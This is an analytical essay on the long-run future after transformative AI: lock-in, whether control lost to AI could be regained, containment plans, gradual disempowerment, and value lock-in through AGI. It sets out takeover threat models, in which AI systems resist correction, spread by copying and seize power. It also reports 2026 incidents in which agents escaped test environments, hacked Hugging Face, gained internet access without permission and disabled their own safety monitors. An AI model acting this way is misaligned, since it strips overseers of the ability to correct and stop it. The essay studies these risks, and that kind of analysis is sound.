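# Irreversibility, lock-in and intermediate outcomes in the long-run future after transformative AI

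## What is the two-outcome picture of the future after advanced AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Writers on the subject mostly mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, or superintelligence, which is far better than any human at nearly every task. How such systems would affect the long-run future, over thousands or even trillions of years, is a question for philosophers as much as for engineers. They disagree about who would end up in charge, whether anyone could later undo the result, and how good the world would then be.

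Much of the debate starts from a picture with only two outcomes. In this picture, the outcome depends on whether people solve alignment in time, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. If they do, humanity stays in control and reaches something near utopia. Otherwise, AI takes over permanently and a good future is no longer possible.

The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* gives the simplest version. An incredibly powerful AI arrives fairly soon, and all humans die immediately unless someone has solved alignment and applied the solution, in which case the result is roughly utopia. Plotted as a probability distribution over the value of the future, this story has two tall peaks, one near 0% of the possible value and the other near 100%. The essay rejects the story, calling it "extremely simplified"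 and attributing it to the "memetic residue" of the community around the online forum LessWrong rather than to any leading thinker there.

The works that people most readily associate with the two-outcome picture each contain only part of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to stating it in general terms. His paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that a standard utilitarian should care less about the speed of technological development than about its safety, meaning the probability that space colonisation eventually occurs. This measure divides futures only by whether colonisation occurs. Bostrom's notion of existential catastrophe is broader, covering human extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value.

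William MacAskill and Guive Assadi quote another remark of Bostrom's in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). He wrote that the concept of existential risk helps most if the probable futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one excellent and the other terrible, and helps less if a wide range of scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are. This claim is conditional, but Bostrom also offered a reason for thinking that the probable futures do fall into two such categories.

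The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company up to a decision about whether to slow down, then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, its misaligned AI takes control, and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI that obeys its overseers, and the world grows enormously rich. Even in this second ending, a small committee controls the AI, rather than humanity as a whole.

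In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the bad outcome would follow if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They claim it would kill every human being. Their claim is about what happens when humans lose control of AI, and it leaves open whether a world that kept control would come close to the best possible one.

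### Four claims in one

The two-outcome picture bundles together at least four claims:

1. Control ends up wholly with humans or wholly with AI.
2. Whoever ends up with control keeps it for ever.
3. Human control leads to a very good future.
4. Loss of control leads to a nearly worthless one.

A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others. If each of the four has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

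The essay on bimodal predictions raises doubts about different parts of the two-outcome picture. Its author expects AI to grow powerful gradually, so that weaker systems will have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could disempower humanity. The author also expects trade with AIs to be easier than many suppose. Both expectations weigh against the claim that either humans or AIs must end up with all the control. Separately, the author suspects that alignment may turn out to be fairly easy and that humanity, though in control, may still never take up the very ambitious moral projects that a near-perfect future would seem to need. Someone who fully accepts the usual fears about AI takeover could still share this doubt about what humanity would do with control.

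One problem with the claim about control is that control comes in degrees. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, but they might lose the power to correct a system long before they lose the power to switch it off. They might also lose control of the systems that run an economy while keeping control of the ones that run an army. Disempowerment is a separate idea, meaning humanity's loss of the power to shape its own future, whether or not people survive.

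### Why control and value are different axes

The claims about who holds control are descriptive, so an observer with no moral opinions could, in principle, check whether people can still shut an AI system down. The claims about how good the future is depend on a moral standard as well as on facts, and so does the concept of existential catastrophe, at least on the definition given above. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares rival definitions of that term, including one based on extinction alone, and discusses the possibility of a more purely descriptive one. The two-outcome picture leaves out futures in which people keep control but things go badly, and futures in which they lose control but things go well.

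Humans could keep control of AI and still end up with a bad future. If engineers solved alignment completely, and one person gained control of all the obedient AI systems and used them to rule the world, no AI would have escaped human control, but the quality of that world would depend on what the ruler wanted. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the value of a perennially stable dictatorship could fall anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on the dictator's aims. Alignment alone doesn't narrow this range, because by definition an aligned AI only has to serve its designers' or users' goals, and some users have terrible goals.

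In the reverse case, AI systems hold all effective power and nobody can overrule them, but they have good values, and people under them live long, healthy and mostly free lives. Many people would call this a good future even though humans had lost control. A commenter on *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about routes to a permanently bad future, argued that concentrated power isn't inherently bad if the superintelligent AI in charge has good values, and the post's author agreed. How good such a world would be depends partly on whether self-government matters for its own sake or only for what it brings, an old dispute in political philosophy that facts about AI can't settle.

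Human survival doesn't determine how good the future is either. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. On many moral views, even a comfortable life for every human would not be enough to make the future good. The same commenter on the post about pathways described a future in which life is good for humans or their descendants while other sentient beings suffer permanently for the sake of mild human convenience, like factory farming on a larger scale.

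The claim that losing control to AI would make the future worthless also needs its own argument, because an AI takeover is very different from an asteroid strike. An asteroid leaves a dead or barely habitable planet. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* observes that after destroying humanity, AI systems would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through the cosmos, which the essay calls a "catastrophe of replacement". Such a future could even pass the test in *Astronomical Waste*, which is whether colonisation eventually occurs.

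If AI killed everyone alive, that would be a moral horror whatever came after it. But the claim that the long-run future would then be nearly worthless compares an AI civilisation with a human one, and that comparison needs a defence. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), suspects that most readers will judge the AI civilisation to be worse. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to judge whether the future would go better under American or Chinese hegemony. This seems right, because a reader who thinks the far future is too obscure to evaluate can't easily make an exception for the one case that supports the two-outcome picture.

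### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi give the most exact statement of the idea that futures are nearly all-or-nothing in value, which they call Dichotomy. It concerns "the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe" in each possible future. Dichotomy holds if the distribution of this difference across all possible futures, weighted by their likelihood, is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take".

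"Bimodal" means that the distribution has two peaks, one at low or near-zero value and one at some high positive value. Each holds a good deal of the probability, and little lies between them. Suppose the best feasible future scores 100 and an empty one scores 0. One forecaster thinks the future will score either 0 or 100, with even odds. Another thinks every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Both expect 50 on average, but only the first forecast is dichotomous. On that forecast, the only way to raise the average is to make the good outcome more likely. On the second, turning a future worth 40 into one worth 50 would also raise it. This is why Dichotomy matters to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe.

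Dichotomy is much stronger than a forecast, because the closing words of its definition require that no available action could move the outcome to the middle of the range. A distribution might have two peaks today simply because nobody has yet tried anything that would lead to the middle. If one feasible policy would reliably produce a half-good future, Dichotomy is false, even if nobody is likely to adopt the policy.

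The definition also leaves out much of the popular picture, including any mention of control or AI. *Forethought's Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the longer paper, loosely describes the good cluster as futures in which humanity survives and flourishes, but the exact wording doesn't require that. MacAskill and Assadi count a civilisation of AIs that had replaced humanity as human-originating, so Dichotomy could be true even if the AI-run futures were the excellent ones and the human-run futures were mostly worthless. The definition doesn't require permanence either, since it concerns the value of the whole future. A takeover that lasted a thousand years and then ended would matter only through its effect on that total value.

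If the four claims held regardless of what anyone did, together they would imply something very like Dichotomy, but Dichotomy would not imply any of them. An argument against Dichotomy also does not show that humans could recover from a takeover.

The high peak in the distribution consists of near-best futures, which achieve most of the value that any feasible future could. An intermediate outcome lies between the extremes in human control, in value, or in both. For example, a world that humans and AIs govern together is intermediate in control but might be superb or awful.

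### What "irreversible" can mean

People call an outcome permanent for several reasons, and the remedy, if there is one, depends on the reason.

Some outcomes are impossible to escape, and extinction is the clearest example. Life under a dominant institution, one whose military and economic power no rival can contest, might be almost impossible to escape for everyone outside the institution. With few of its resources, it could watch any group that might threaten it and stop that group from building weapons or a rival power.

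In other cases, a way out exists but would take more resources than anyone is willing to commit. This can happen under defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. A group appalled by how its neighbours run their territory could attack them, but would suffer ruinous losses. The defender's advantage can end. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders until new ways of attacking overcame them. Technological maturity, the point at which nearly every technology that can exist already does, is of interest because no invention would then remain that could make the way out easier.

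Sometimes leaving a state of the world would be easy, but the people with the power to do it never want to. MacAskill thinks these cases are among the central ones. He suggests that citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse their regime, because somebody would have designed them to. He also imagines a person who can edit their own mind and who installs a wish to obey a favoured religious teacher, along with a wish to keep that wish. Value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals of a person, an AI system or an institution, might one day free such people, but a ruler who saw this risk would try to prevent it.

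It also matters for whom an outcome is irreversible. A dictator could resign tomorrow, while the dictator's subjects may have no way to force a resignation. Similarly, after a loss of control to AI, humans might be unable to take power back even if the AI systems could return it at any time. Someone who says that a takeover would be permanent is therefore predicting both that humans could not reverse it and that the AI systems would never choose to.

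### Rival definitions of lock-in

The usual word for permanence in this literature is "lock-in", and its definitions differ on this point. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophe as being "locked into a bad set of futures". Those futures might have no humans, a civilisation that has collapsed beyond recovery, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

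Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject that definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) because "impossible to change" makes sense only relative to somebody's abilities, and it is often hard to say whose abilities count or what options they have. For example, it is unclear whether beings can make changes that their creators built them to dislike, though in one sense nothing stops them.

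Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and significantly less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having any real chance. Suppose that three value systems have 40%, 30% and 30% chances of guiding the world's powerful actors in the long run, and that after a war or treaty the chances are 98%, 1% and 1%. This counts as lock-in whether the losing systems became impossible or merely unwanted. The probabilities are those that a very well-informed observer would assign after seeing millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather as random.

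The two definitions classify some cases differently. If a regime's subjects could abolish it but its makers designed them never to want to, it is clearly locked in on the uncertainty definition and only doubtfully on Ord's. The eventual exhaustion of usable energy in the universe fits Ord's definition because it is almost impossible to change, but it doesn't fit the uncertainty definition because no event in human history caused it or reduced uncertainty about it. The uncertainty definition also covers changes that nobody would describe as a prison. For example, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe independent groups that send colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

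They acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash ruler who fixes society around a first guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it is still willing to. Most people would see a large moral difference here. Ord's wording at least suggests this difference, since the thoughtful society could still change course.

MacAskill calls the uncertainty definition the best he knows of but prefers another term, "persistent path-dependence". An event has this kind of effect if it could easily have gone otherwise, if its effects last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if those effects predictably change the expected value of the far future.

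His reasons are partly about language. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, so it leaves out rulers who could change things but won't. Defining it as any state that persists doesn't work well either. A loose standard of persistence includes things that no one would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because that society keeps changing even though it never escapes the cycle. The uncertainty definition also has no sharp line at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant", so lock-in under that definition is really just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

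The more important reason is that MacAskill wants a term that plainly includes events that shape the future without fixing any visible feature of it. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the world's hegemon after aligned superintelligence is created. MacAskill thinks the system of government might change dramatically over time in either case, so an observer might still be very unsure what it would eventually look like. Yet which country won could still make the far future better or worse in expectation.

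Writers still use the older term "lock-in", though not always with the same meaning. Five months after MacAskill's essay, he and Assadi used it for civilisation entering a state, or the pull of a state, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Here Are The Pathways* grants that "persistent path-dependence" may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and gets the point across. It applies the word to features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are mainly concerned with the lock-in of the values of all powerful actors, and they count only cases that last at least millions of years. Of these last two standards, a tyranny of two thousand years would easily meet the first but be far too short for the second.

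## Could humans regain control after losing it to AI?

Whether humans could regain control depends partly on how "loss of control" is defined. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, uses the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", which makes a loss close to permanent by definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it more broadly, as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which people might later regain. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these definitions with many others and found no consensus. The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether control can be regained.

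### The argument for permanence

The usual argument that an AI takeover would be permanent has three steps. A capable system with its own goals has reason to resist correction. Because it is software, it can run in many places, so switching off one copy doesn't stop it. Its power advantage then grows until no human coalition can reverse it.

The step about resistance assumes that the AI system pursues goals. Bales (2024) sets out the reasoning in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Money, technology and other forms of power help with almost any goal, so many kinds of goal-driven systems would have reason to seek them. Such a system would also have reason to stop people from shutting it down or building a competitor, because either would usually leave it achieving less. Giving it better goals would help, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

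How hard a system would resist human efforts to regain control depends on how broad its goals are. Bales imagines a stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. By contrast, a system that only has to advise on one trade within the next minute gains little from controlling civilisation. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop the broader kind of goal. Narrow goals are less of a safeguard if seizing power is easy enough because, as Bales notes, systems with such goals might then agree to do it together and share the benefits.

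Copying helps a system survive only if the copies have somewhere to run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Today people run nearly all of these. A system that defeated humanity tomorrow would soon need someone to repair the power stations and make replacement chips. This dependence would shrink as robots took over industrial work, so the argument that humans could never regain control could grow stronger even if AI systems became no more intelligent.

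Early detection could also make this step fail. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a system has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify and has no backup elsewhere. If people noticed the problem during this period, they might be able to end it with fairly little disruption. Later, they might have to disrupt infrastructure that millions of other people use.

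The last step requires an AI's advantage to keep growing. Bales suggests this might happen if AI tools help researchers build better AI tools, or if profits from AI pay for more research. Either process could run into diminishing returns. A fast-growing system might also have rivals. If several AI systems competed for power, humans could form alliances with some of them, and even less sophisticated AI under human control might narrow the gap. A system that risked defeat might prefer to trade with humans, much as nations often trade for what they could try to take by war.

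Rival AI systems would protect humans only if they didn't side with one another. Bales notes that this depends on whether humans have anything to offer in an alliance and whether AI systems have better ways of cooperating among themselves. A long contest between AI systems could also leave humans with no influence, even if no system won.

The argument also assumes that AI systems would never give power back. Bales raises the possibility that disempowerment would be temporary. A system has reason to control people while it benefits from their labour or they could interfere with it. If it became so capable that neither mattered, it might leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow. A system with insatiable goals wouldn't, because it would have a use for the land and energy that people depend on, whether or not they posed a threat. To keep power for ever, it would also have to preserve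 its goals and guard against revolt.

Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are radically more capable than humans and pursue power without limit, but he regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative. This seems fair, and it applies more strongly to the claim that disempowerment would be permanent, which requires the assumptions to remain true after a takeover.

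### Losing control in part

Bales distinguishes between power over others, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and power to achieve one's own ends. The argument for permanence treats power as a single thing that one side has and the other lacks. But a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains a great deal of the second kind of power without taking any from the patients, who gain some too. AI systems could likewise become very powerful without making humans less so, although they might gain that power by taking resources that humans need.

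Bales then distinguishes three ways in which humans could lose power:

- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but the players consent to it and benefit from it, so this isn't domination.
- **Incapacitation:** People lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
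- **Disenfranchisement:** Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Humanity could be disenfranchised without anyone being incapacitated. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. This division might arise because the systems care slightly about human autonomy, or because humans have weapons destructive enough to make Earth not worth fighting over, though it might not last.

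The distinction matters for recovery because what people have lost affects their means of getting it back. A dominated population that still runs its own farms and power stations has some leverage, much more than starving people have. In the galaxy case, people on Earth might live very well and still have no prospect of gaining a say over the rest of the galaxy, so the least painful form of disempowerment could be among the hardest to reverse.

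Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, starting from a different definition of control: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A government might be in control while its citizens are not, and a group that loses control of a lower-level task might keep control of its larger aims. They also argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI may disrupt the systems that people rely on. Recovery would then mean repairing those systems rather than taking control back from an AI.

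### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the AI system from causing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up.

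The mildest degree, deviation, covers events that cause limited harm and that people can easily stop. In one example, a coding system wiped a company's database despite instructions not to change anything. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and its main example is human extinction.

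Stix and colleagues use economic damage to set the boundaries. Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment. Strict loss begins at existential catastrophe, the top of their scale, which they put at roughly $550 trillion. They offer this upper boundary only as an illustration because they found no accepted figure for it.

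A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the cost, which started at about $30 billion. Eight of these scenarios were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict scenarios ended in extinction. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

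The eight-to-four split counts only what writers have described in detail, so it isn't evidence that a real loss of control would probably be recoverable. The measure of persistence is also weak, because Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate it separately and used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity. Their chart therefore can't distinguish a low-cost loss of control that lasts forever from a high-cost one that ends within a year. They also leave out disempowerment because it is so uncertain. A future in which humans survive comfortably under AI systems they can never overrule has no clear place on the scale, although it is one of the outcomes to expect if the argument for permanence is right.

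### What an emergency response would involve

Gruetzemacher's framework describes what people could do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. It uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which includes only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher proposes only prevention. For cases where control could be regained, the proposed response is containment, then removal of the threat, then rebuilding.

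Containment means cutting an AI system off from the infrastructure it needs, so that it can no longer act freely even if it isn't destroyed. The mildest measures affect at most a single data centre. Stronger ones restrict computing, networks or robots more widely. The strongest involve an emergency shutdown of power or production, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve these extreme measures for cases in which human disempowerment is imminent.

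As a rule of thumb, authorities should take a measure once the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measure would do. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because officials would have to accept a near-certain catastrophe to prevent a worse one, perhaps on incomplete evidence and within hours. A government might be able to contain a system and still hesitate for too long. For this reason, Gruetzemacher argues that secure food supplies and backup power would indirectly lower the risk from AI by making leaders more willing to act.

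The right kind of containment depends on whether the system is working against its operators. Several AI systems might interact too quickly for anyone to supervise them, even if none of them is seeking power. Automatic circuit breakers suit these accidents, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Gruetzemacher thinks that companies and governments could install them now without much political difficulty. Against an AI system that deliberately resists, authorities would tighten restrictions step by step and keep each one in place until they had verified that lifting it was safe.

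The threat must be gone before the restrictions end, or people will be in roughly the same position as before. If the loss of control was an accident, switching off the mechanism through which the systems coordinated may be enough. Removing a hostile system could be far harder. The surest method is to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected networks and computers, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept either unless the damage had already approached an existential scale.

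Rebuilding then has to repair the harm from both the incident and the response. Gruetzemacher would judge the recovery by more than its speed. A recovery that restored the electricity supply but concentrated power among a few people would be inadequate, because it would limit what humanity could do next. Humans would have regained control from AI, but only a few of them would hold it.

It is much less clear whether any of this is feasible against a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher draws on researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, who argue that security engineers can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence could get around. For example, robots could need regular authorisation from hardware under human control, and power plants could keep physical off switches that no software can override. Such measures might make an otherwise impossible recovery possible,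 though still very difficult.

These proposals assume that systems which are secure today would remain secure against a superintelligence, which someone who expects a takeover to succeed would dispute. The framework also leaves out how people would detect an incident and confirm what was happening, though Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents may unfold faster than humans can make decisions. It covers international coordination only briefly, even though no country could manage a major incident alone without intruding on others. The framework shows that regaining control could be possible, but whether people managed it in time would depend on the parts it omits.

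### The gradual route

An emergency plan takes effect only if an emergency triggers it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that humans could lose control to AI without one. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. This could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its users ask.

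This process has no obvious moment for reversal because many of the individual steps are sensible. A company that replaces its accountants with AI gets cheaper accounts. A ministry that uses AI to draft regulations gets them sooner. Neither decision takes away humanity's power to shape its future, and reversing either would mean giving up its benefit. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say exactly when control was lost.

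Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that there is no sharp point at which humans no longer have a say. Russell also describes an earlier point that is much harder to see, when the time left before losing control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to keep it. Most people he talks to believe that this point has already passed.

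Regaining control would become harder the longer people waited. Gruetzemacher's framework includes a scenario called "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI across critical sectors over several years while their own skills fade and oversight weakens. Giving up AI might reduce a company's profits early on, but later it might force hospitals to close because nobody remembers how to run them without it. A company or country that returned to human labour alone would also fall behind its rivals. People would lose leverage too, because strikes achieve little once the strikers' work is no longer needed.

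One reply to this argument is that aligned AI systems could help prevent the problem. People could ask them to watch for lost influence, represent ordinary citizens in negotiations and design agreements that stop harmful competition. Another reply is that people can have influence without working. Retired people, for example, own property and vote, and governments still pay attention to them. Some critics would also deny that handing over decisions amounts to disempowerment, as long as people consent and can take the decisions back.

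Defenders of the argument can answer that aligned AI serves whoever controls it, which may be a small group, and that competition rewards those who give their AI systems the most freedom. Property and votes protect people only while states enforce them, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or military service would have less reason to enforce them. The argument is that people would keep the formal right to take decisions back from AI long after using that right had become too damaging.

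Defenders of the gradual argument seem right that reversal would become harder over time, but that doesn't show that it would ever become impossible. A slow loss of control leaves years for elections, laws and protests, which a sudden takeover would not. To show that the loss would be permanent, defenders would have to identify a point after which people could no longer bear the hardship of reversing it or force others to bear it, and nobody has done so convincingly.

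Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, typically a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms caused by AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, which interact and weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

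The scenario Kulveit and co-authors describe is gradual, like the accumulative type, but it need not end in collapse. The economy could grow and public services could run well even if humans had no influence. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative case, each harm might be reversible on its own, but the combined effect is irreversible. A government could therefore respond successfully to every incident and still fail to prevent collapse, if society never fully recovered from one before the next arrived. On Apollo Research's scale, every incident before the last might count as a deviation or a bounded loss.

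### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave AI companies practice in stopping systems that had exceeded their authority. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said this was an unintended result of the agents trying to solve the evaluation. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. Russell says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

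*Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations.

Later that month, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access without permission. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September and reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI contained the model and paused training of its most capable systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

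During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

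Within a week of the restart, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. OpenAI disclosed this in a report and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent prepared an unauthorised action but never carried it out.

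Russell calls this year's events "significant loss of control events". Some of them arguably also fit a United Nations scientific panel's description, under which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stix and colleagues would probably classify them as deviations, provided the damage stayed below $1.4 billion. None of them clearly meets the definition that Gruetzemacher uses, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly by that definition's standard.

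People who think control is recoverable can point out that the companies contained these agents, repaired at least some of the weaknesses and went back to work. The companies also paused without a government order, even though Russell describes them as trapped in a race in which a company that stopped until it had solved the control problem would go out of business. But the pauses hardly test that claim. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and a company can survive an 11-day pause far more easily than one lasting the years that solving the control problem might take.

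People who expect a loss of control to be permanent can point to the same events. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until more than a week after the Hugging Face attack began. At least one safeguard reportedly failed when the company needed it, and agents weakened others soon after the security overhaul. If people struggle to supervise systems they can still switch off, they have little reason to expect to do better with stronger ones.

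None of these recoveries tested the argument that a loss of control would be permanent, because its premises didn't hold in these cases. The agents seem to have been pursuing the tasks in front of them rather than lasting power. They depended on computers, networks and electricity that people controlled, and they had no advantage that could grow until governments and companies could no longer challenge them. Stopping many such agents would show little about whether people could stop a system with far-reaching goals, its own industrial base and a decisive lead. The record also omits any incidents that nobody noticed.

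We can learn more from the incidents about the people and procedures that early detection depends on. By some accounts, OpenAI responded faster in September than in July. If its pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, it began on the day of the incident, but Condon reports that the company decided to halt training on 25 September. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and they involved different failures. The faster response also came in the case where the agent had less access to the outside world.

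## How could AI keep an institution or a set of values in place for millions of years?

To last forever, a human regime would have to preserve its goals and hold off every challenger, as would AI systems after a takeover. Past regimes have failed because leaders died, populations rebelled or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove these causes of failure. They think an institution built with AGI could feasibly pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

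MacAskill gives the example of a country, company or alliance that dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last for ever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, perhaps by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. As the AI systems in service learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

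Four things must be possible for such a scheme to work:

1. The institution can record its goals in enough detail and keep the record intact.
2. It can build AI systems that carry out those goals.
3. Those systems keep the same goals as they learn about the world.
4. No disaster, rebellion or rival destroys the institution.

### Recording the goals

A written constitution can't answer questions that its writers never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise, because they wrote down too little of what they believed. A stored mind would preserve far more. If engineers learn to run a copy of a particular human brain in software (whole-brain emulation), an institution could consult emulations of its founders about new cases long after the founders died.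 Without that technology, an AGI could discuss borderline cases with the founders at length, until it could judge new ones as they would have.

The institution's goal could be to make decisions democratically, ban certain weapons, honour a particular religion or do whatever some group of people would have wanted. This variety matters because if AI could preserve only one kind of value, the long-run future might depend very little on who built the institution.

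A mind in software is a long string of digits, which a computer can copy exactly. Hardware sometimes corrupts a digit, but redundancy can correct this. Suppose each copy of a record independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, at least three would have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001%. Going from three copies to five takes two-thirds more storage and makes failure about 30 times rarer. For a long enough message, codes more efficient than repetition can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while lengthening the message by only a small constant factor.

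Running a mind is harder than storing one, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. The simplest remedy is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Each extra machine cuts the error rate by a similar proportion, so for a computation with *w* operations, the number of machines per step only has to grow in proportion to log *w* to keep the overall risk constant. A computation with a billion operations is a thousand times longer than one with a million, but it needs only about 50% more machines per step. The total number of operations, including the repeats, grows as *w* log *w*.

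Any fixed amount of redundancy will eventually fail. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter, Trammell, asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory and assumed that the computer resets each bit to the majority value among its copies once a day. With a single copy, a bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would probably contain about a million errors by then. With five, it has about a 99.99% chance of containing none.

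This calculation assumes that someone keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware. A magnetic disk left alone could lose its magnetism, and no error-correcting code could then recover the data. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole computer. If a single event has a 0.1% chance of destroying every copy in a building, adding more copies there cannot bring the risk below 0.1%.

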